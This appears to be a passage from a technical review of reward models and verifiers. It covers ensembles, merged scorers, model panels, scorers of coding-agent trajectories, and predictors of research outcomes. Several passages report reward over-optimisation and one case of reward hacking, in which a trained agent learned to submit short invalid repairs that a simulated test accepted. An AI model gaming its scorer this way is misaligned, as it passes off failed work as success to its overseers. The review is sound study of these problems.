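Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it. The results conflict less for best-of-n, where both studies found that ensembles select better responses than single models. The clear failures in Eisenstein and colleagues' study came from reinforcement learning, which moved the generator much further from its starting point than best-of-64 does. Coste and colleagues also saw some over-optimisation in reinforcement learning until they added a small penalty for moving away from the original generator.

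The rest of the difference probably comes from what each study counted as an error. The first study treated the gold model's score as the truth, so if the gold model overvalued lists, members that learned to do the same would have counted as correct. The wrong labels presumably had little pattern, and averaging handles such errors well. Eisenstein and colleagues used human annotations, which can have consistent biases, and they looked at what the trained generators wrote.

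Biased annotations can't be the whole explanation, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way on texts far from the training data. Their study seems the better guide to practice, because real users don't have a gold model that is right by definition.

The studies also differ on which rule works best. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues found the minimum and the variance penalty safer than the mean. In the second study, the mean was usually at or near the top, and conservative rules were slightly ahead only for summaries scored by small models. Afrin and Shihab compared several rules on 120 GSM8K problems, with five reward models and 32 candidates per problem. The mean picked a right answer for 12 problems, the minimum and a penalty for disagreement each did so for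 13, and the best single model did so for 9. A difference of one problem is too small to favour any rule, and the generator was so weak that only 3% of its attempts were right. The mean looks like a reasonable default, but the conservative rules are worth trying when the ensemble's members are small or their labels are noisy.

### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. Yu, Wu and Block note that organisations typically train only one per domain, so their method uses a single model to penalise unfamiliar candidates. Other work tries to keep some of the benefit of an ensemble while using less memory and computation.

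Most of a reward model's parameters are in its *backbone*, the language model underneath the scalar head. If the backbone has *M* parameters and the head has *L*, then an ensemble of *k* separate models has *k*(*M* + *L*) parameters. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares this ensemble with two designs that have fewer parameters.

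One design puts *k* heads on a single backbone and trains everything together, for a total of *M* + *kL* parameters, where *M* is the size of the backbone and *L* is the size of each head. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters, and one forward pass over a candidate produces all *k* scores. However, all the heads use the same internal representation of the text, so if it doesn't capture the difference between a right and a wrong solution, none of the heads can tell them apart.

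The other design gives each member a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small trainable addition to the backbone. Training leaves each large weight matrix *W* unchanged and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this can mean training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If an adapter has *A* parameters, the ensemble has *M* + *kL* + *kA* parameters. This design saves memory but saves much less computation, because each adapter changes the representation, so the backbone must process the candidate separately for each member.

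Adapters alone worked badly, because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. Train the whole backbone with *k* heads on one set of preference data.
2. Add an adapter for each member, then train only the adapters and heads on a second set.

They used ensembles of three members to choose among 50, 100 or 200 responses, and had GPT-4 compare each choice with a response from an older model. All three types of ensemble beat a single reward model. The separate models and the adapters did best, which fits the idea that fully sharing a backbone reduces diversity somewhat. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, train their adapters to differ from one another.

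Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic about shared backbones in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*. In reinforcement learning with the minimum rule, their shared model with three heads reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models. It needed only one pass through the training data, whereas each separate model took three. They tested one dataset and one size of reward model (1.3 billion parameters), so it is hard to say whether their result or that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues is more typical.

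The starting model may matter more than the design. *RewardUQ* compared small heads on a frozen backbone, adapters, and two methods that don't train several members, and none was best throughout. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model. Adapters did better when training started from a general language model. *RewardUQ* measured accuracy and calibration on pairs of responses, not how well each method selects from a large pool.

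### Merging the members into one model

*Weight averaging* avoids running several ensemble members. A method called WARM finetunes several reward models separately, then averages each parameter across them to get a single model. Scoring takes the same compute as with one reward model, but the method still requires training every member.

Averaging models' weights can give a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose a toy model multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It returns the input unchanged whether its weights are 1 and 1 or −1 and −1, so averaging the scores of those two models also gives the input. But averaging their weights gives 0 and 0, and a model with those weights always returns 0. Weight averaging therefore needs members with similar weights, which in practice means finetuning them from the same pretrained model. That rules out using different pretraining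 runs, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The merged model also gives only one score, so it's impossible to take the minimum of the members' scores or penalise their disagreement.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, a paper first posted in December 2025, create the diversity inside a single model and then merge it away:

1. Start from a finetuned language model and make eight copies, or *experts*, of the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately.
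2. Train the enlarged model on preference pairs. One shared expert handles every token with a weight of 0.75. For each token, a small network picks some of the other seven experts, which divide the remaining 0.25.
3. Merge the eight experts into one by averaging their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short training run on 1,000 preference pairs sets the weights of the others.

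The result has the same size and speed as the original. Fu and Xue measured the costs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Training time | Time to score a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 hour | 0.38 seconds |
| Four separate models | 4 hours | 1.54 seconds |
| Eight experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 0.91 seconds |
| Eight experts, merged | 2 hours | 0.38 seconds |

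The evidence on quality is less clear. On pairs of replies that annotators had ranked for helpfulness, the merged model picked the preferred reply 57.6% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the mean of four separate models and 44.6% for a single model. Guessing would give 50%, so the single model did worse than chance, and the other two methods did not do much better than chance.

A judge model compared responses from generators trained by reinforcement learning with different scorers. The best merged model won 22.0% of its comparisons with the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. A version that used four experts per token during training instead of six won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The gold score still fell after its peak but stayed well above the single model's. Fu and Xue didn't test best-of-n, so the method's main established advantage for selection is its efficiency.

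### Agreement between models from different developers

Models from different developers probably vary more than models that differ only in random seed. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses a panel of such models and trains no scorer. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solve the problem once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work. The method then selects the candidate whose answer matches the most panel members' answers.

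Liu predicts how well a panel will do from three statistics: the members' average accuracy *a*, the correlation $\rho$ between their errors, and the probability *s* that a member who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. In the model behind the prediction, each problem has its own difficulty, and difficult problems make all members more likely to fail together. The probability that all *M* members agree on the same wrong answer is

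$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)\kappa + j}{\kappa + j}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

If four ensemble members are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of problems. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, all four are wrong on 12.3%. Even with that correlation, if a wrong member gives the most common wrong answer only half the time, all four give that answer on just 0.8% of problems. Members can often fail on the same problems without much harm, as long as their wrong answers differ.

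Over seven sets of problems, the predicted accuracy of the panel's majority answer was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The largest error was on AIME 2025, with 53.1% predicted and 43.3% observed. These predictions use a refined version of the formula that allows for several popular wrong answers. The simple formula predicted that the panel would agree on a wrong answer for 41% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, but the panel did so for 14%. Making a prediction requires labelled problems from the same field, although running the panel doesn't.

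The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models from one family and 0.47 for models from different families. To separate the effect of correlation from that of accuracy, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of those models. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Less correlated errors can help, but the benefit varies a lot.

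Liu also compared the panel with trained reward models, using the same 12 candidates from Qwen3-235B for every method:

| Method of choosing | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the candidates | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Process reward model, 72 billion parameters | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
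| Outcome reward model, 72 billion parameters | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| Panel of four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect scorer | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The panel was at least as good as every trained model on all four sets. On MATH, its lead is statistically significant over both process reward models but not over the outcome reward model. On GPQA, its lead is not significant over the larger process reward model or over a plain majority vote. The trained models were mostly built for maths, so GPQA also tests them outside that subject.

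The panel's advantage is partly that its members are strong enough to solve the problems themselves. On AIME 2024, the panel's own majority answer was right on 21 of 30 problems (70.0%). When it had to select from the 12 candidates, it could get only 17, because none of the candidates was right on the other 13. The panel also generates four full solutions per problem, while a process reward model only reads the candidates. Starting with two models and running the others only when those two disagree cuts the average to 2.2 solutions per problem on MATH, with an accuracy of 95.6%.

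The four models agreed on 85% of MATH problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were right. Liu examined the six GPQA questions where the grader marked a unanimous answer wrong. Two were grading mistakes. On each of the other four, the models had all made the same mistake for the same reason. On one, they all gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

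For code, Liu counts two programs as agreeing if they give the same outputs on a shared set of inputs, because exact matching would not work for most programs. Programs that behaved the same across the whole panel passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel was split.

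## Scoring what software agents have done

To fix a bug, a software agent searches the project, opens files, runs programs and reads error messages, often for dozens of turns. It then submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. An outcome model can read this whole trajectory and estimate the probability that the patch works.

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 Python projects. Each task has hidden tests. Some fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and must keep passing. A trajectory gets the label 1 if its patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

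### From a long record to a single label

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, set the format that later scorers mostly follow. They joined the task description, every action, every observation and the patch into one text, and finetuned a 32-billion-parameter model to continue it with "YES" or "NO". The score is the normalised probability of "YES". They trained on 2,636 trajectories, half of them successful. Using the score to choose among 16 attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 20.6% to 32.0%. A perfect scorer would have reached 42.8%, so theirs achieved about half of the possible gain.

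A trajectory is much harder to score than a few lines of arithmetic. Pan and colleagues collected successful trajectories from stronger models, and these averaged about 19,000 tokens, yet a single label covers the whole trajectory. An agent that diagnosed the fault correctly but mistyped the last edit gets the same 0 as an agent that never found the right file.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, try to recover some of this lost information during reinforcement learning. The agent's own model uses the reference repair to compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task. The better attempts get a slightly higher reward, but not enough to lift a failed attempt above a successful one. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 32.1% to 34.7%.

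Length also causes a simpler problem, which is that a scorer can only read so much text at once. Shum and colleagues measured what this costs when a scorer chooses among 32 attempts:

| Longest readable trajectory | Trajectories the scorer could read | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 tokens | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 99.5% | 73.0% |
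| 256,000 tokens | 100% | 74.4% |

With the shortest limit, selection does about as well as a single attempt by the stronger agent (67.0%). Selection can never pick a correct repair whose trajectory is too long for the scorer to read, and hard tasks tend to produce the longest trajectories.

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Master* that success rates fell as the number of turns rose in all four of their training sets. A scorer could therefore also predict success fairly well from length, without understanding the code. Length probably helps more to tell easy tasks from hard ones than to choose between attempts at the same task.

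### Training on 100,000 trajectories

Shum and colleagues used far more data to build their scorer, SWE-RM. They collected over 400,000 trajectories from agents based on Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4, of which about 100,000, from roughly 170 projects, were usable. They removed tasks that no agent had solved, because their tests are often unfair, and used two successful trajectories for every failed one. The scorer has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token.

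Choosing among 32 attempts with SWE-RM raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. On the same two agents, Pan and colleagues' verifier reached 51.2% and 65.4%, slightly worse than a single attempt. Its 32,000-token limit probably explains much of this poor performance. A method that generated new tests and ran them on each patch reached 54.6% and 67.6%.

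Scorers trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally improved as the number of candidates grew, but those trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar trajectories. An agent can attempt a repair in a huge number of ways, and a scorer trained on few of them will sometimes give a very high score to a failure. A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain such a failure.

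Increasing the number of trajectories from 25,000 to 100,000 improved selection only slightly, but it made the scores more reliable, which mattered for another use.

### Equal selection, unequal scores

Shum and colleagues trained two early verifiers, A and B, on 20,000 trajectories each. Selecting trajectories with A raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 percentage points, and selecting with B raised it by 4.5. When they used each verifier's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

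Best-of-n uses only the top score for each task, so it can hide large differences in the rest. Shum and colleagues therefore added two measures that use every score. *AUC* is another name for AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far the scores are from true success rates. It sorts *n* trajectories into *M* bins by score, here ten, and computes

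$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of trajectories in a bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that succeeded and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average score. Suppose 60 of 100 trajectories score about 0.9 and 45 of these succeed, while the other 40 score about 0.2 and 12 succeed. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

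A toy example with two tasks shows how the measures can disagree:

| | Task 1, good patch | Task 1, bad patch | Task 2, good patch | Task 2, bad patch | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer P | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Scorer Q | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Both scorers rank the good patch first in both tasks. But Q scores the bad patch in task 1 above the good patch in task 2, which lowers its AUC, and its middling scores are far from the actual outcomes.

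Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update makes a sampled trajectory more likely in proportion to its score, so every misjudged trajectory pushes the agent in a wrong direction, whether or not it has the top score. Shum and colleagues use this to argue that low AUC and poor calibration cause unstable training.

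The argument is plausible, but it doesn't quite fit the training method in the main experiments, which first subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task. If a scorer overrated all of those attempts by the same amount, the error would cancel out. Training depends instead on how well the scorer separates attempts at the same task, including those below the top, and neither measure captures exactly that. The two verifiers also differed in several ways. Verifier A was trained on a mixture of agents and datasets with two successes per failure, while verifier B was trained on one agent and one dataset with four failures per success. The experiment shows that equal selection gains don't guarantee equal value as a reward, but it doesn't show which difference caused the collapse.

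A good scorer can improve on a reward based on tests alone. When Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test-based reward, the trained agent solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With a poorly calibrated scorer trained on 5,000 trajectories, the agent solved 15.0% of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 30.0% for an agent trained on tests alone.

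The ratio of successes to failures in the training data mostly affected calibration:

| Successes to failures | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | Solved, Flash | Solved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

This is probably because a scorer learns how common success is in its training data. At 1:8, only 11% of the training trajectories succeed, while Max succeeds in 67% of its attempts. The 56-point difference is close to the measured error of 0.541. At 2:1, the training data happen to match Max's success rate. This kind of error moves most scores in the same direction and leaves the ranking mostly intact, so it does little harm to selection. But it would mislead someone who read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance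 of success.

AUC can also be a poor guide to how well a scorer selects attempts. On Flash's attempts, SWE-RM and Pan and colleagues' verifier had similar AUCs (0.783 and 0.776), but choosing with SWE-RM solved 62.0% of tasks and choosing with the verifier solved 51.2%. As in Singh and colleagues' study of logic translations, the AUC mostly compares attempts at different tasks, so a scorer can get a high AUC largely by recognising which tasks are easy.

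### Verdicts with reasons

SWE-RM outputs a score without an explanation. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a model of the same size to write an analysis of the trajectory before answering "YES" or "NO". They started with 258,000 trajectories from a single agent and dropped those longer than 64,000 tokens or without a patch.

Hu and Chong trained their model in two stages. For the first, they had GPT-5.5 compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and write down what made the difference. They rewrote these comparisons as analyses of single trajectories and finetuned the model on 10,390 of them. They then used reinforcement learning on about ten times as many trajectories, with a reward of +1 when the model's verdict matched the test results and −1 otherwise.

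They tested each stage on 43,445 trajectories from tasks outside the training data. The last row is a simple baseline for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | Successes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 0.3% |
| After finetuning | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |
| Always answering "YES" | 66% | 100% | 0% |

Two thirds of the test trajectories succeed, so the finetuned model is no more accurate than always answering "YES". It is more useful because it recognises most failures, but only the final model clearly beats the baseline. On R2E-Gym, one of the three sources of tasks, even the final model was 62% accurate, compared with 68% for always answering "YES".

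The final model still accepts 36% of failed attempts, which matters most on hard tasks. If only 30% of an agent's attempts succeed and the model's error rates stay the same, just half of the attempts it accepts will be successes. Hu and Chong haven't yet tested whether the model improves selection, which would need a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

### Simulating the tests

In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict test results. It reads the patch, the relevant code and the tests, reasons through them, and writes a simulated test report that ends in a 1 or a 0. Each candidate's score is the average of three runs. Choosing among eight attempts this way raised the share of tasks solved from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two older verifiers that answer "YES" or "NO" directly reached 59.4% and 59.6%. Song and colleagues used the same kind of simulator with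 a stronger agent and raised the share from 61.4% to 70.8%, where a perfect scorer would have reached 76.2%.

These gains aren't comparable with SWE-RM's because the simulator's prompt includes the hidden tests and the reference repair, so it can check a patch against the right answer. A new fault has no reference repair yet. The simulator is useful when a repair and tests already exist but the software is difficult to install and run, which is common in training data. Sun and colleagues used it to train agents on 16,600 tasks from 3,763 projects without getting any of the projects to run.

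Even with the answer provided, the 32-billion-parameter simulator agreed with the real tests on only 75.4% of trajectories. When trained on 4,000 examples, the simulator was 71.2% accurate with written reasoning and 57.8% accurate without it. When Sun and colleagues used a version without reasoning as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent's trajectories suddenly became much shorter after about 20 steps. The agent had learned to submit short, invalid repairs that the simulator accepted.

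### When the label is wrong

All these scorers are trained on test results and evaluated against them, but passing a test doesn't always reflect good work. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 successful trajectories from eight models and classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried edits blindly, broke things that had worked, didn't check its repair, or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

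Calling an attempt a lucky pass is a judgement about its process, and the patch may still be good. If it is, the label 1 is correct for choosing a finished patch. The label is more of a problem when someone uses the trajectory to train another agent, or takes its score as a sign that the same approach will work again. The 10.7% also depends on the cutoff Sahoo and colleagues chose. Their score partly measures similarity to other successful attempts at the task, so a sound but unusual approach loses points.

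Tests that reject correct work produce wrong labels. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of these tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working repair that gives the function a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

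Some labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the tests, such as a run ending before the agent submits its code. Early in Song and colleagues' reinforcement learning, about a fifth of the agent's runs hit a limit before it submitted anything, and these runs received a reward of 0. When the researchers tested the unsubmitted code, they found that 24.3% of these runs had solved the task. They changed the training to submit the code automatically at the limit, for half the usual reward.

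Errors like these make a scorer's accuracy hard to interpret. Some of the failures that Hu and Chong's model "missed" may be correct repairs that the tests rejected. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no agent solved, which eliminates impossible tests but leaves those that an agent occasionally passes by guessing the right name.

Memorisation adds to the problem. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the official fix or specific wording for some tasks, so the models must have seen those tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter that the tests required but the task didn't mention. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it thought higher scores no longer meant better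 programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks contained errors.

Memorisation could also inflate selection gains. A scorer whose base model was trained on the official repairs might score a patch highly because it resembles one of them, even if the scorer cannot judge repairs to new faults.

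## Predicting the results of actions not yet taken

A plan, unlike a finished patch, doesn't contain enough information to determine its result. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that reasoning about a plan can't beat the best guess possible from the plan itself, because reasoning adds no evidence. Written checks can keep improving a score in arithmetic, where the best guess is certain to be right, but the best guess about a research plan often isn't, and improving on it requires new evidence, such as a small trial run.

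The training labels also depend on real-world results, which sometimes arrive months after the plan is made. Researchers therefore train on old plans whose results are known. A language model may have seen those results in pretraining, as with SWE-bench Verified.

### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of ideas from papers that had tested both on at least three benchmarks, and labelled the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and added a retrieval agent, which searches for related papers and summarises them. This system picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no finetuning. When the model was finetuned to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%,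 perhaps because the reasoning it learned from was its own and not very good.

For these percentages, the model judges each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and a pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first idea would score 0%. An untuned model's 52% is therefore well above chance, although the paper describes untuned models as no better than guessing.

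Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers, who worked on 45 difficult pairs from their own fields. A majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researchers in each field, chosen with hindsight, were right on 27 in total. The system's seven-pair lead over the majority vote is encouraging, but with only 45 pairs it could be luck.

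To prevent leakage, every test pair included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024. The retrieval agent could only fetch papers from before that date, and the descriptions of the ideas left out their results. A cleaner test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half written by an AI system and half by researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, and the system got 21 right (63.6%). With so few pairs, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 47% and 78%. A rule that always picked the new idea, or always the existing method, might have done well too, depending on how many of the new ideas beat the existing methods.

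The system could also have learned shortcuts, such as preferring the newer or longer idea. Its accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas lowered it only a little. It slightly favoured longer descriptions. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it didn't. No single shortcut explains the results, since a system that relied completely on one would be right on close to 0% of the pairs where it didn't point to the winner. A combination of several could still explain part of them.

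Mule and colleagues showed that much smaller models can learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks and sorted them by the gap between the two results, in standard deviations of the results on that leaderboard. They used the same strict scoring rule.

| Model | Gap of about 1 | Gap of about 2 | Gap of about 3 | All test pairs | Pairs from other fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
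| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 18.4% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, finetuned | 70.9% | 85.6% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, untuned | 61.9% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 61.1% | 46.0% |

The finetuned model's advantage over GPT-5 disappears on the 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. The model may have learned mostly about language benchmarks. But these pairs were also newer and included near-ties, so the change of field may not be the only reason. The ideas in the main test date from the same years as the training ideas, and Qwen3-8B's pretraining data may have included some of the papers.

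Mule and colleagues also tried their models on Wen and colleagues' test data, where the best one scored 67.5%. They compare this with untuned GPT-4.1, but finetuned GPT-4.1 had reached 77%. Their best model had learned through reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning, which often became superficial. For instance, it would call one idea "more recent" when neither description gave a date.

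Experiments in the natural sciences may be harder to predict. On *SciPredict*, a set of 405 prediction tasks from physics, biology and chemistry, language models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%.

### Predicting how large an effect will be

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict numerical scores instead of choosing between options. Three language models proposed 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, then implemented and ran them. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five untuned models received each program, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 of the changes and divided each change's effect on the score by the standard deviation of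 the effects for that task.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

*R²* is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual effects, so it is 1 if they lie exactly on a line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The slope is the average increase in the prediction when the actual effect is one unit larger. *R²* for Claude Opus 5.5 varies a lot by task, from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on toxic comments. The results may overstate how well the models would do in practice, since a real pool of ideas wouldn't include any that were meant to fail.

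Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large effects. When the actual improvement was 2 units, the best model predicted only about 1.2 on average. However, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a slope below 1, because it can't foresee everything that makes an effect large. Someone choosing an experiment needs to know the average actual effect for a given prediction, and by that measure the models overestimate effects. For Claude Opus 5.5, dividing R² by the slope gives 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80, so a predicted improvement of 1 unit went with an average actual improvement of about 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models.

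Picking the better of two ideas is easier than predicting their exact results because many errors cancel out. Suppose two ideas would reach accuracies of 80% and 85%, and a model predicts 70% and 72%. Both predictions are at least 10 points too low, and the gap between them is too small, but the model still picks the better idea. Errors about how hard the task is or how the metric behaves don't change the choice, as long as they affect both predictions in the same way. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, found that language models were unreliable at forecasting absolute results, so they had the models rank candidates instead.

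The difference can be put in numbers. If scores and results follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, Lee and colleagues show that the proportion of pairs ranked correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7, which gives 75% accuracy at picking the better idea in a pair. An accuracy of 64% needs a correlation of only 0.43, so a scorer can reach it while explaining 18% of the variation in results (an R² of 0.18).

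### What 64% accuracy is worth

Suppose someone can run only one of two ideas and uses a scorer that picks the better idea in 64% of such pairs. A coin toss would pick it half the time, so the scorer adds 14 better choices per 100 decisions. If the scorer is equally accurate on close and lopsided pairs, it achieves 0.14 / 0.5 = 28% of the gain over a coin toss that would come from always choosing the better idea. The share is larger if its mistakes are mostly on close pairs, where the worse idea is only slightly worse. In the normal model, the share equals the correlation between score and outcome, so it is 43%.

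This improvement is useful when an experiment takes 103 hours and the prediction takes little compute. Wen and colleagues' 64.4% is also slightly low, because they counted every answer that changed with the order of the ideas as wrong, and random guessing would get about half of those right. But accuracy could be lower in practice, since their dataset left out ties and two ideas from the same generator may be closer in performance than two from a published paper.

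Predicting which of two ideas will score higher doesn't show whether either is worth running. The idea more likely to win can even have the lower average score. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but it averages only 0.31.

Accuracy on pairs is an even weaker guide to how well a scorer chooses from several ideas. Eight ideas form 28 pairs, and a scorer that ranks 18 of those pairs correctly is 64% accurate. It could reach that accuracy while selecting the best idea, if it ranks all 7 pairs containing that idea correctly and 11 of the other 21. It could also reach it while selecting the worst idea, if it ranks all 7 pairs containing that idea incorrectly and 18 of the other 21 correctly.

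The normal model rules out such extremes. In that model, a scorer with 64% accuracy on pairs gets 43% of the best idea's advantage over the average idea, however many ideas there are. Adding candidates makes up for a weak scorer only slowly. Lee and colleagues calculate that a scorer with 61.5% accuracy would need 907 candidates to match what one with 79.4% accuracy gets from eight. The 79.4% figure is the accuracy of their finetuned 9-billion-parameter model at predicting which of two machine-learning programs would score higher. It fell to 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training.

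Foster and colleagues measured selection from a larger pool directly. At each step, their research agent wrote 15 candidate programs, an untuned language model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Over 20 machine-learning tasks, the agent's average score was 0.711, compared with 0.684 when the candidate was chosen at random. Running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the best gave 0.748, so the tournament achieved about 42% of the possible gain. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score rose to 0.729, or about 70% of the possible gain, even though the pilots took some of the agent's time.

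### Forecasting real events

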